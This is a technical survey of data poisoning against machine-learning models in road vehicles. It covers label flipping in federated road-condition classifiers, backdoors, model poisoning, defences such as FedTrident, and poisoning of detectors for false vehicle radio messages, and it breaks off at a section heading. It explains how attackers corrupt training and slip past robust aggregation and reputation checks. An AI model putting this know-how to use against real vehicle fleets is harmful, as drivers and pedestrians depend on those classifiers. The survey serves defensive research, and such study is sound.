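# Data poisoning in vehicular machine learning: label flipping, backdoors and model poisoning

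## How vehicles learn from data and where an attacker can interfere

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model during training. The attacker alters the training examples or the learned values themselves, so that the finished model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Road vehicles use such models to recognise lanes, signs and pedestrians in camera images, judge whether the road ahead is dry or icy, predict how nearby traffic will move, and check the safety messages that vehicles send one another by radio. Researchers have tried three forms of poisoning on these tasks. In label flipping, the attacker gives training examples false labels. In a backdoor attack, the model learns a hidden response to a chosen pattern or object. In model poisoning, a vehicle that takes part in shared training sends in false results.

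The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Real attacks have been rare since then, which NIST attributes to the access they require. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Somebody also submitted near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. All of these systems kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers relied on that. None of these cases involves a road vehicle. The evidence about cars comes from experiments in which researchers assume that an attacker already controls some of the vehicles or data.

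### Training on labelled examples

Most of the models discussed here learn by supervised training, from examples paired with correct answers, called labels. If a car's front camera photographs a wet road, the photograph is the example and "wet" is its label. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, give a possible set of six labels for such pictures, ordered from least to most dangerous: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow, ice.

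A neural network turns the pixel values into six probabilities, one for each label. The result depends on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (ResNet-18, a fairly small image network that Liu and Papadimitratos tested, has about eleven million.) A loss function measures how far the output lies from the label. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. If "wet" gets a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6; at 0.9 it falls to about 0.1. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the parameters a small step the opposite way:

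$$w \leftarrow w - \beta \, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w, D)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $D$ for the training data, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on that data and $\beta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats the step many thousands of times.

This procedure checks the network's answers only against the labels, not against the road itself. If somebody has changed a wet road's label to "dry", the photograph produces a high loss whenever the network correctly answers "wet", and every training step that includes it moves the parameters towards the wrong answer. A single false label among thousands does little, because the correctly labelled wet roads have the opposite effect. The damage depends on how many examples of the class carry the false label. A developer who tests the finished model against labels from the same corrupted source will find nothing wrong.

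### From the sensor to the finished car

Training data come from the vehicles' sensors, which vary considerably between manufacturers. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), Tesla relies on eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), while Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars. Anyone who controls a recording car, or the link over which it uploads its recordings, can insert, delete or alter data.

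Annotation comes next. Liu and Papadimitratos expect labels to come from driver feedback or annotation tools, and developers can also pay outside firms to label the data. A dishonest annotator, or an intruder in the firm's systems, can change labels without altering the images, which is all that label flipping requires. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can contribute images but somebody else labels them, so the attacker alters the features of the examples, here the pixels, and leaves the labels unchanged. NIST considers this a realistic threat wherever the attacker cannot control labelling, though clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples.

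Few developers collect all their training data themselves, and public datasets include data from contributors the developer does not know. NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models.

During training, an attacker can also target the code and the parameters. The attacker could be an employee, a cloud company that runs the training for a customer, or the developer of a software library that the training program depends on. The change can be inconspicuous. NIST cites an attack that manipulates only the randomness in the training procedure and still lowers the model's performance on chosen classes.

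Many developers download a model that someone else has trained on a large general dataset. They then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller dataset of their own, such as road images from one country. Before fine-tuning, the supplier controls every parameter. Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor the supplier has planted. NIST describes "latent" backdoors that attackers design to survive when the customer retrains only the last few layers of the network.

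At deployment the developer installs the model in vehicles. An intruder who reaches the car's computer or the system that distributes updates could swap in altered parameters, a threat that ordinary software security has to address. A much easier attack, called evasion, leaves the model unchanged and alters what its sensors pick up. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone recount, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier read it as 80 km/h. Evasion can require as little as a line of sight to the camera, whereas data poisoning, in their comparison, generally requires privileged access to the data or model pipeline.

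In machine learning, the term "data poisoning" normally excludes evasion, but some writers on transport use it more broadly. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang, Wang and Ban also apply it, "with a little abuse of the terminology", to false inputs at the moment of decision, such as fake satellite-positioning signals. Figures for "poisoning" from that literature may therefore describe models whose training no one tampered with.

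### Federated learning

The pipeline described so far gathers all data in one place. In federated learning, vehicles keep their recordings, train the model on them, and share only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, which hold photographs and typed text too private to upload. Researchers have since applied it to vehicles, where privacy laws in Europe, California and China give a similar motive.

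Training proceeds in rounds. A server picks some of the registered clients (the vehicles that take part) at random and sends them the current model, $w^t$. Each selected client $k$ trains this model on its own $n_k$ examples and returns the result, $w_k^{t+1}$. The server then takes the weighted mean of the returned models:

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_k^{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

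where $S_t$ is the set of clients in that round. Suppose three vehicles hold 600, 300 and 100 images. Their models count for 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the new one, and if a certain parameter stands at 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0 in the three models, its new value is 2.16. The server sends the new model out in the next round and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

A client may send its whole model or only its update, the difference $w_k^{t+1} - w^t$ between the model after local training and the model it received. Because the averaging weights add up to one, the mean of the models equals the old model plus the mean of the updates. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks worked poorly when the networks had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same parameters, the averaged network performed better than either original.

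An attacker can exploit this formula because it includes every update the server receives. A false update shifts the new model in proportion to the client's weight and the size of the false values, and the plain mean does not limit that size. Many designs therefore replace the mean with robust aggregation, a family of rules that limit the effect of outlying updates. Errors also persist, because each round starts from the model produced in the previous round. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) lists this among the gaps in existing defences, since a server that expels a malicious vehicle still has the model that the vehicle helped to corrupt.

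Deciding which updates are outlying is difficult because honest vehicles differ so much. A car in the mountains may record snow for months, while one on a southern coast may never record any. Such uneven data is called "non-IID", meaning that the local datasets are not independent samples from one common distribution. McMahan and colleagues designed their method to cope with uneven data and showed that it could, but uneven data still makes defence harder. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) point out that legitimate updates from road images vary enough to hide malicious ones. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) use an earlier impossibility theorem to show more generally that the more the clients' data differ, the more vulnerable any learning algorithm is, including those that their designers call robust.

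The server cannot resolve doubts by inspecting the recordings, because the system is designed to keep them from it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) noted that privacy mechanisms can make attacks harder to detect and correct. In *Secure Distributed Learning for CAVs*, Najjar, Huang and colleagues (2025) encrypt the most sensitive parts of the updates so that the server can combine them without reading them, because it might otherwise be able to reconstruct a vehicle's camera images. The same encryption would also prevent the server from checking those values for poison.

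Credentials help only to hold vehicles accountable. In the system that Liu and Papadimitratos describe, each vehicle holds credentials from a certification authority, sends its model through a secure channel under a short-lived pseudonym, and can lose its access after misbehaviour. These measures establish that a registered vehicle sent the update, but not that the vehicle trained its model on correct labels.

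Some designs do without the server. Each vehicle trains locally, exchanges models with the vehicles to which it has a connection, and replaces its own model with a weighted mean:

$$w_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ij} \, \tilde{w}_j^{\,t}$$

Here $N_i$ contains vehicle $i$ and its neighbours, $\tilde{w}_j^{\,t}$ is the model of vehicle $j$ after local training, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one for each vehicle. *Decentralized Federated Averaging* (2021) deals with a method of this type. Without a server, no single machine's failure stops the training, but nobody can compare all the updates of a round in one place. A false model reaches the attacker's neighbours first and spreads from them in later exchanges.

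### What the attacker changes

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of training examples. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes the standard form of the attack for shared training. The malicious clients, those under the attacker's control, all use the same source class and target class, and each relabels all its source-class examples as the target class. If the source class is ice and the target class is dry, the global model becomes more likely to classify ice as dry road. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's architecture, the loss function or anyone else's data.

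In model poisoning, a malicious client sends an update that the attacker has chosen, regardless of its local data. This requires deeper access than label flipping. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), an attacker can poison data just by influencing what a client collects, but must interfere with the learning software itself to send false updates.

A backdoor is a different sort of category because it is defined by what the model ends up doing. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a sticker on a road sign, and then gives the output the attacker chose. An attacker can create a backdoor through poisoned training data, with or without false labels, through false updates, or through a tampered model from a supplier. A paper may therefore refer to both a backdoor and model poisoning in the same experiment, where the backdoor is the aim and model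 poisoning is the method. On the road, a backdoor can resemble evasion because in both cases somebody places an object in view of the camera. However, a trigger works because of something the attacker did during training, whereas evasion exploits a weakness the model already had. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test data.

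Data poisoning and model poisoning also overlap. A client that can send any update can train on poisoned data and send the result, so model poisoning can reproduce every data-poisoning attack. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this trivial. It is much less obvious that data poisoning can reproduce every model-poisoning attack. In 2021 the *Field Guide* still described the difference in power between the two as not fully understood. It observed that one malicious client can ruin a whole training process with false updates, while data poisoning may need many clients to do serious damage.

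Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a version of the reverse a year later for personalised federated learning, in which each participant keeps its own model tied to the shared one. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and that a participant who supplies enough honest data will recover the model it prefers. Under these conditions, if an attacker can steer the shared model to some target by sending false gradients that converge, there is also a poisoned dataset that brings the shared model as close to that target as the attacker likes. Linear and logistic regression meet the conditions. The deep networks that interpret vehicle camera images do not have convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them. It is still a reason not to dismiss data poisoning as the weaker attack, but the actual gap has to be measured in experiments.

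According to the same paper, data poisoning may be harder to catch than sending false gradients, which is more likely to arouse suspicion. A participant who trained correctly on a false dataset can hand over the dataset and prove that every computation followed the rules.

### Goals, knowledge and measures

A targeted attack is meant to cause one chosen error, such as classifying ice as dry road, while an untargeted attack is meant to worsen performance overall. NIST instead uses the terms "integrity violations" and "availability breakdowns", and reserves "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a small number of chosen samples. According to NIST, untargeted poisoning usually shows up in routine performance figures because it degrades them badly. A targeted attack can be harder to detect this way because it can leave most of those figures almost unchanged.

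The effect of a targeted error depends on its direction. In their 2025 study, Liu and Papadimitratos consider only attackers who make a hazardous road look safer than it is. They leave the reverse case to future work. Flipping labels that way would make cars slow down or pull over for no reason, which harms traffic flow more than safety.

Experiments also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them and can at most query the finished model. Gray-box settings fall between the two. White-box experiments are useful as a worst case but tend to overstate what an outsider could do. The attacker in the 2025 road-condition study is more limited. Each malicious vehicle has access only to its own images and cannot influence which clients the server selects, and malicious vehicles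 make up less than half of the clients.

Four measures recur in the experiments on vehicles. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test data that contain no trigger. Source recall is the share of source-class cases that the model still classifies correctly, or $TP/(TP+FN)$, where $TP$ counts the cases it gets right and $FN$ those it misses. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test cases on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. The attacked cases are those of the source class for label flipping and those that contain the trigger for a backdoor. The poisoning rate, a measure of the attacker's effort, is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

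A made-up example shows why one figure is not enough. Suppose a test set contains 100 images for each of six road conditions. Before the attack, the model gets 95 right in every class and confuses the rest with a neighbouring class. After an attacker flips training labels from ice to dry, the model recognises only 70 ice images, calls 20 dry and 10 wet, and classifies the other images as before.

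| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Source recall (ice) | 95% | 70% |
| Attack success rate (ice read as dry) | 0% | 20% |
| Hazard-weighted error | 6.7% | 22.8% |

An operator who watched only clean accuracy would see a loss of about four points and might blame the weather. The last row uses a measure proposed by Liu and Papadimitratos, who rank the classes by danger and multiply each count of test images by $(e/2)^{|i-j|}$, where $i$ and $j$ are the positions of the true and the predicted class and $e \approx 2.718$. A correct answer has weight 1, a confusion between neighbouring classes about 1.36, and ice read as dry road, five places away, about 4.6. The weighted error is one minus the ratio of correct answers to the weighted total. The formula is symmetrical, so it penalises braking for imaginary ice as heavily as speeding over real ice, which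 is odd in a measure of safety.

The attack success rate needs a baseline because models confuse melted snow with ice even without an attack, and only the errors above that baseline are due to the attack. Poisoning rates are also easy to misread in federated learning, where papers often report the share of malicious clients instead of the share of poisoned examples. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, all clients hold equal amounts of data and one image in six shows ice, then flipping every ice label on the malicious clients alters about 3.3% of all training examples but a fifth of the ice examples.

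## Label flipping in road-image classifiers

A classifier that labels road images as hazardous or safe divides all possible images into two regions. The decision boundary between them consists of the images for which the model gives both labels equal probability. Training on false labels shifts this boundary, and the shift can be calculated when the false labels are all wrong in the same direction, such as when they all mark hazardous roads as safe.

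### How false labels move the boundary

Take a model with only two labels, "hazard" and "safe". For an image $x$, let $p(x)$ be the true probability that the road is hazardous. Some pictures are ambiguous (a dark patch may be water or fresh asphalt), so $p(x)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker now changes a randomly chosen share $r$ of the hazard labels to "safe" and leaves the safe labels alone. An image then carries the label "hazard" only if the road is hazardous and the attacker has passed it over, which happens with probability

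$$q(x) = (1-r)\,p(x).$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's output matches the label frequencies in its training data. An ideal model, with unlimited data and enough parameters, would therefore learn $q$ instead of $p$. It reports a hazard when $q(x)$ exceeds one half, which means

$$p(x) > \frac{1}{2(1-r)}.$$

With $r = 0.3$, the threshold rises from 0.5 to $1/1.4 \approx 0.71$. If a picture has a 65% chance of showing a hazard, the model outputs 0.455 and the car treats the road as safe. The model still classifies pictures above the threshold as hazards, but its output is only 0.7 even when a hazard is certain. At $r = 0.5$, the threshold reaches 1 and the model never classifies a picture as a hazard.

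A developer who knew $r$ could undo the damage by reporting a hazard whenever the output exceeded $(1-r)/2$, here 0.35. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) takes a related approach and corrects the loss function with estimated noise rates. But the developer first has to suspect that something is wrong with that class.

With more than two labels, flipping labels also strengthens the target class. If the attacker changes a share $r$ of "water" labels to "dry", the learned probability of water falls to $(1-r)p_{water}$ and that of dry rises to $p_{dry} + r\,p_{water}$. Dry overtakes water when $p_{dry} > (1-2r)\,p_{water}$. At $r = 0.3$, this happens if dry was more than 0.4 times as likely as water before the attack.

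Real networks depart from this calculation in several ways. Simple models cannot represent the ideal boundary, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* points out that even mild noise can reduce linear models to nearly random guessing. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared model types on handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression, a linear method, lost seven percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one.

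Large neural networks have the opposite problem, because they have enough parameters to memorise individual false labels. *Reducing Flipping Errors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaced 30%, 60% and 80% of the training labels in an image collection with random ones. Accuracy fell late in training as the network fitted the random labels. The damage therefore depends on when training stops, which the formula does not take into account.

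Federated learning differs from training one model on a mix of correct and flipped labels. A malicious car that relabels all its water pictures trains at $r = 1$, and the server averages its parameters with those of honest cars.

### Random, targeted and optimised flips

How many labels an attacker must change depends on how the attacker chooses them. If a dataset has six classes of equal size and the attacker gives random examples random wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of image until five sixths of all labels are false. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that real networks come surprisingly close to this limit. They performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than every false one, even when the noise favoured one false label.

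Targeted flips change labels from one source class to one target class. Once half of the source class is mislabelled, the correct label is no longer the most common one for those images. This requires flipping about 8% of all labels, compared with 83% for random flips. Test errors soon reveal random flips, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still counts them as an effective denial-of-service attack because the developer notices only after paying for the training.

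In optimised label flipping, the attacker picks the individual examples whose false labels do the most damage, which usually requires knowledge of the model. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies an attacker who controls part of each batch of training data and can flip a limited number of labels in it. This attacker could be, for example, a dishonest annotator, an intruder, or a participant in shared training who receives the global model in return for data, as every car in federated learning does. The experiments on road images use plain targeted flips, in which malicious cars relabel everything in the source class, so they do not measure the most damage that label flipping could do.

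### One hundred simulated cars

The fullest test is the FedTrident study of March 2026, in which Liu and Papadimitratos simulated a server and 100 cars. In each of 60 rounds the server picked 20 cars at random, and each of these went through its own images three times. The images come from the Road Surface Classification Dataset, a collection of one million pictures from car-mounted cameras. There were three tasks with just under 60,000 training images each:

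- friction, with the six labels from dry to ice
- material, with asphalt, concrete, mud and gravel
- unevenness, with smooth, slightly uneven and severely uneven

Thirty of the cars were malicious and relabelled water as dry, gravel as asphalt, and severely uneven as smooth. In the friction task this makes $r$ about 0.3 and falsifies roughly 5% of all labels, assuming classes of similar size.

The table gives percentage results for three of the six networks, first without the attack and then with it. The server used plain averaging and no defence.

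| Network and task | Source recall | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1, friction | 75.68 → 38.12 | 3.40 → 32.96 | 86.08 → 80.48 |
| EfficientNet-B1, material | 79.25 → 51.17 | 4.75 → 25.20 | 80.15 → 74.63 |
| EfficientNet-B1, unevenness | 80.53 → 39.42 | 8.08 → 29.42 | 74.48 → 65.48 |
| DeiT-Tiny, friction | 77.32 → 25.52 | 3.44 → 48.40 | 86.54 → 77.89 |
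| DeiT-Tiny, material | 80.61 → 44.88 | 3.79 → 30.85 | 80.31 → 72.83 |
| DeiT-Tiny, unevenness | 78.80 → 30.03 | 7.02 → 45.47 | 74.08 → 60.93 |
| ResNet-18, friction | 72.28 → 44.88 | 5.84 → 30.85 | 85.26 → 72.83 |
| ResNet-18, material | 82.24 → 35.49 | 3.07 → 44.13 | 80.36 → 70.17 |
| ResNet-18, unevenness | 67.90 → 46.74 | 9.93 → 50.34 | 74.65 → 69.14 |

Across all six networks and three tasks, the attack lowered source recall by 43 points on average, raised the attack success rate by 36 and lowered overall accuracy by just under 10.

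Two of the ResNet-18 rows are doubtful. The friction figures under attack match those for DeiT-Tiny on material to the second decimal. Nearly all the other source recalls and attack success rates for friction are multiples of 0.04, as they would be if the test set had 2,500 pictures of water. The figure 30.85 is not a multiple of 0.04, but it fits 3,750 pictures, a quarter of the material test set. The material results were probably entered in the friction row by mistake. The unevenness figures under attack also appear in the July 2025 study by Liu and Papadimitratos, which simulated 40 cars instead of 100. Neither error would change the averages much, but EfficientNet-B1 is the safer example for friction.

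The attack in that example did more damage than the ideal calculation would suggest. At $r = 0.3$, a water picture should be reclassified as dry only if dry is at least 0.4 times as likely as water. Such pictures should be fairly rare, since the clean network mistook only 3.4% of water pictures for dry road, but the poisoned network mistook 33%. Source recall also fell by about eight points more than the attack success rate rose, so the attack moved some water pictures into untargeted classes as well.

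The damage grows with the share of malicious cars. In the 40-car study, EfficientNet-B1 recognised 80% of water pictures without an attack, but only 68%, 60% and 55% when 20%, 30% and 40% of the cars were malicious. *DEFEND* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) tested shares up to one half. Its attack success rate on friction was 11% when a fifth of the cars were malicious and 73% when half were. One half is also the share at which the model stops predicting the source class altogether in the ideal calculation.

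Uneven data again made the attack more successful. The FedTrident attack on EfficientNet-B1 had a success rate of 18.5% when every car had the same mix of road conditions and 33% with the default uneven mix. The researchers did not test a more uneven mix, although data from a fleet spread over several climates might well be more uneven than the default.

### Measures that miss the attack

In the study's hardest task, the network had to identify friction, material and unevenness at once, choosing among 27 combined classes. Malicious cars relabelled wet mud as dry, smooth asphalt. ResNet-18's recall on wet mud fell from 73% to 42%, but its overall accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 59.5%.

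If a class makes up a share $\beta$ of the test data, misclassifying all of it lowers overall accuracy by at most $\beta$. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, derived this limit for a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, which came from road junctions in Melbourne. The attack relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which was 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks used for training. The model then classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

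The limit holds for any classifier, but the experiment is less convincing. Misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not fall. Perhaps the clean model already misclassified many trucks as cars. Its accuracy was only about three points higher than that of a program that always outputs "car". There were also only about 260 truck recordings in total, so a few test clips can noticeably change the attack success rate.

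Liu and Papadimitratos propose a safety-weighted accuracy called global accuracy of safety. It is one minus the hazard-weighted error described earlier, so mistaking ice for a dry road lowers it more than mistaking a wet road for a dry one. Mistaking water for a dry road, which is the attackers' aim in the friction task, has a weight of 1.85. Without an attack, EfficientNet-B1 and DenseNet-121 both classify about 86% of friction images correctly, but their safety-weighted accuracies are 74.2% and 80.6% because EfficientNet-B1's mistakes are more hazardous on average.

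The measure is much less useful for noticing the attack. For EfficientNet-B1 on friction, it fell by 5.7 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by 5.6. Water and dry are only two places apart on the scale, and the measure still averages over all classes. A flip from ice to dry would affect it more, but the study doesn't include that experiment. The measure is harder to interpret in the 27-class task because someone has to rank every combination of wetness, material and roughness in a single order of danger. An error from one end of that ranking to the other then counts about 2,900 times as much as a correct answer.

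Source recall and the attack success rate show the attack far more clearly. Dahme recommends checking a table of true against predicted classes after every training run. This table would show both measures.

### From FLARE to FedTrident

Liu and Papadimitratos have published three defences, each building on the last: FLARE in July 2025, DEFEND in December 2025 and FedTrident in March 2026. All three focus on the network's output layer, which has one neuron for each label. A car that has learned to label water as "dry" pushes the parameters of the water and dry neurons in the opposite direction to an honest car. Honest and malicious cars make similar changes to the remaining neurons. This observation comes from LFighter, a general defence presented in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022).

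FedTrident first has to work out which labels are under attack. For each car $k$ and output neuron $l$, the server computes $\Delta_{k,l}$, the change in that neuron's parameters. It then gives every neuron a score:

$$S_l = \Big(\sum_k \lVert \Delta_{k,l} \rVert\Big)\,(1 + I_l)$$

The sum measures how far the cars have moved the neuron's parameters in total. $I_l$ measures how much the cars' changes differ in direction. It is one minus the average cosine similarity between each car's change and the mean change, so it is zero if all the changes point the same way. If the changes at two neurons both add up to 10, but $I_l$ is 0.1 for one and 0.7 for the other, their scores are 11 and 17. The server takes the two highest-scoring neurons to be those of the source and target classes.

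Next, the server compares the cars' changes at those two neurons. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, sorts the updates into two groups. The server treats the denser group as poisoned and leaves it out of the average, because malicious cars all train toward the same goal while honest cars drive on different roads in different weather. The server can also test the new global model and return to the previous one if source recall has dropped or attack success has risen too much.

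Each car also has a rating, which starts at 0.8. An accepted update adds 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. A rejected update subtracts 0.15 the first time, 0.30 if the next is rejected too, and 0.45 after that, so three rejections in a row bring the rating to zero and the server expels the car. DEFEND subtracted a fixed 0.20 for each rejection, so expelling a car took four. FLARE counted rejections and gave no credit for good updates. The server picks a fifth of the cars in each round, so a typical car takes part about once every five rounds and can't reach a third rejection until around round 15.

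By then some of its updates may have slipped through. FedTrident therefore subtracts the expelled car's past contributions from the global model:

$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M_a}\sum_t \Delta w_a^t$$

Here $\Delta w_a^t$ is the update that the server accepted from car $a$ in round $t$, and $M_a$ is the average number of updates accepted in those rounds. The formula is an approximation because it does not correct the updates from the other cars, which trained on a model that the attacker had helped to shape. This matters more the longer the attacker has taken part.

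With the full defence, average source recall under attack was 81.1% and the attack success rate was 3.4%, compared with 76.3% and 5.2% without any attack or defence. Overall accuracy was about one point lower than without the attack. The higher source recall is surprising, and the results for ResNet-18 on friction suggest a partial explanation. Source recall there was 61% with filtering alone, 75% with expulsion added, and 88% when past contributions were also removed, compared with 72% for the clean model. Removing past contributions may overcorrect, because honest cars have already pushed the boundary part of the way back by then. This cannot be the whole explanation, because EfficientNet-B1 exceeded its clean recall even before past contributions were removed.

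The earlier versions did less well. In the 40-car study, FLARE raised ResNet-18's source recall on friction from 51% to 57%, when the clean model reached 77%. Liu and Papadimitratos themselves described the remaining gap as huge. (The attack success rates in that study are hard to use. For DeiT-Tiny on friction, source recall and attack success add up to 107%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same pictures.)

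DEFEND's results on three networks did not hold when Liu and Papadimitratos tested it on three more for the FedTrident study. On the first three, its average source recall was 79.8%, against 77.2% without an attack, and they concluded that it performed as well under attack as without one. On DenseNet-121, one of the later three, source recall for friction was 60% under attack with DEFEND and 78% without an attack. FedTrident has done well on all six networks, but DEFEND's later results are a reason to wait for tests on other networks before relying on FedTrident.

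General defences, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, left a much larger gap in source recall. Even the best older method in each test, counting FLARE, fell an average of 18 points short of the clean source recall.

FedTrident also coped with attackers who changed their target label. They relabelled water as wet, a less conspicuous error, for ten rounds and as dry for the other fifty. EfficientNet-B1 recognised 79% of water pictures with FedTrident, 70% with DEFEND and 37% with no defence. However, all the attackers switched at the same time, so their updates still resembled one another. Attackers who made several different flips at once would be a harder test of the rule about the denser group.

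### What the defence takes for granted

The server has to be trustworthy, since it reads every car's output-layer parameters and the cars cannot hide them by encryption. It also keeps a running total of each car's updates. ResNet-18 takes up about 43 megabytes, so storing one total for each of a million cars would take about 43 terabytes. For the optional check, the server needs labelled pictures of the source class that no attacker has tampered with, and it has to get them from somewhere other than the cars.

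The study also assumes that fewer than half of the registered cars are malicious, but this does not guarantee an honest majority in every round. With 30 malicious cars among 100, a random draw of 20 contains 11 or more of them slightly less than 1% of the time. If the server expelled no cars, the chance of at least one such round in 60 would be about 40%. One such round would not necessarily defeat the filter, since it looks for the denser group and not the smaller one. DEFEND, which uses the same rule, kept the attack success rate for EfficientNet-B1 on friction below 7% even when half the cars were malicious, though on material it reached almost 20%. Malware that spreads through one manufacturer's cars is a more serious threat to the assumption because it could take over most of a fleet at once.

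DEFEND and FedTrident always divide the updates into two groups and reject one, so once the server has expelled the malicious cars, it can only reject honest ones. Those most likely to be rejected are cars from the same town in the same weather, whose updates resemble each other. The small loss in overall accuracy suggests that this did little harm to the model in the experiments, but owners may still object if their cars are expelled for no reason. FLARE instead used a clustering method that does not need the number of groups to be set in advance, which Liu and Papadimitratos justified by noting that some rounds may contain no poisoned updates.

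Finally, the ratings work only if the server can recognise a car from one round to the next, and the vehicles' pseudonyms complicate this because they last only minutes or hours. In FedTrident, the server can link a car's contributions within one training run but not between runs. An expelled car could therefore return in the next run with a new rating of 0.8, unless the server reports it and the certification authority revokes its credentials. If a run outlasts the pseudonyms, the authority must also help link the car's contributions, which reduces the privacy that federated learning was meant to protect.

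### Traffic signs and model cars

There is less work on traffic signs, and it is older. In 2024, Sameera, Vinod and colleagues published LFGuard, a defence for vehicle networks with several layers of servers, and tested it on traffic-sign data. According to Liu and Papadimitratos, LFGuard feeds the output-layer activations of each car's model into a support vector machine, a standard classification method, which flags malicious models. It needs a trusted dataset that is representative of the cars' data, and it rejects malicious models without expelling the cars that send them.

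Ben Chaabene (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained models on physical SunFounder PiCars, which are programmable toy-sized cars with a camera. A single malicious participant that was available for most of the training reduced source recall by over 25% and overall accuracy by 20%, twice the average accuracy loss in the 100-car simulation. The small fleet is a likely reason, since the thesis reports detection scores for only three vehicles, and one attacker would be a third of that fleet.

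In Ben Chaabene's defence, FALCON, both the cars and the server check for malicious updates. Each car looks for anomalies locally, the cars vote on one another's updates, and the server analyses the relations between them with a graph neural network. FALCON identified over 90% of the malicious updates and brought the attack success rate below 5%. These results with three cars may not hold for voting among thousands, most of which never meet.

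In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), a protected program on each client, here a car, measures the global model's accuracy on local data and sends the result to the server with the update. This takes far less computation than comparing parameters. However, the tests used handwritten digits and small pictures of everyday objects. The global model may also score low on data from a car that has recorded only snow, even if the test is honest.

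## Poisoned training data in detectors of false vehicle messages

Radio messages can warn a car that another vehicle is braking round a bend, where its cameras cannot see. In the American standard, each equipped vehicle broadcasts a basic safety message about ten times a second. The core of each message gives the vehicle's position, heading, speed, acceleration, size and steering-wheel angle, according to *Vehicle information exchange needs for mobility applications*, a US Department of Transportation report. The signal reaches about 1,000 metres. European vehicles send a similar Cooperative Awareness Message.

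A false message can cause an accident. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, notes that an automated car will brake for a message reporting hard braking ahead, whether or not the braking vehicle exists. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers to recognise false messages, but an attacker who poisons a classifier can get false messages past it.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

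Vehicles sign their messages with short-lived certificates, like the credentials they use in federated learning. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American design, in which a central system issues the certificates and collects reports of misbehaviour. A valid signature shows that an enrolled vehicle sent the message and that nobody altered it in transit, but whoever controls an enrolled vehicle can sign a message giving any position or speed. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) points out that certificates exclude only outsiders without keys.

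Misbehaviour detection checks the content instead. A car that reports a speed of 20 metres per second should move two metres between messages. If its reported position stays the same, either the speed or the position is false. A programmer can write this rule by hand, but it misses a car that adds the same 50 metres to every position, because the distance between successive positions is still correct.

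A classifier can learn subtler signs from examples. For each message, a program computes a list of features, such as the reported speed, the change in position since the sender's last message and the agreement with what nearby vehicles report. The label is "benign" or "malicious". Training works as it does for road images, but the networks are much smaller. One used in two of the studies below has 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 32 neurons, and about 7,100 parameters, compared with eleven million for ResNet-18.

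If the classifier misses a false message, the car may brake for nothing. If it rejects a true one, the car may ignore a real emergency, and an honest driver could be reported.

### The VeReMi datasets

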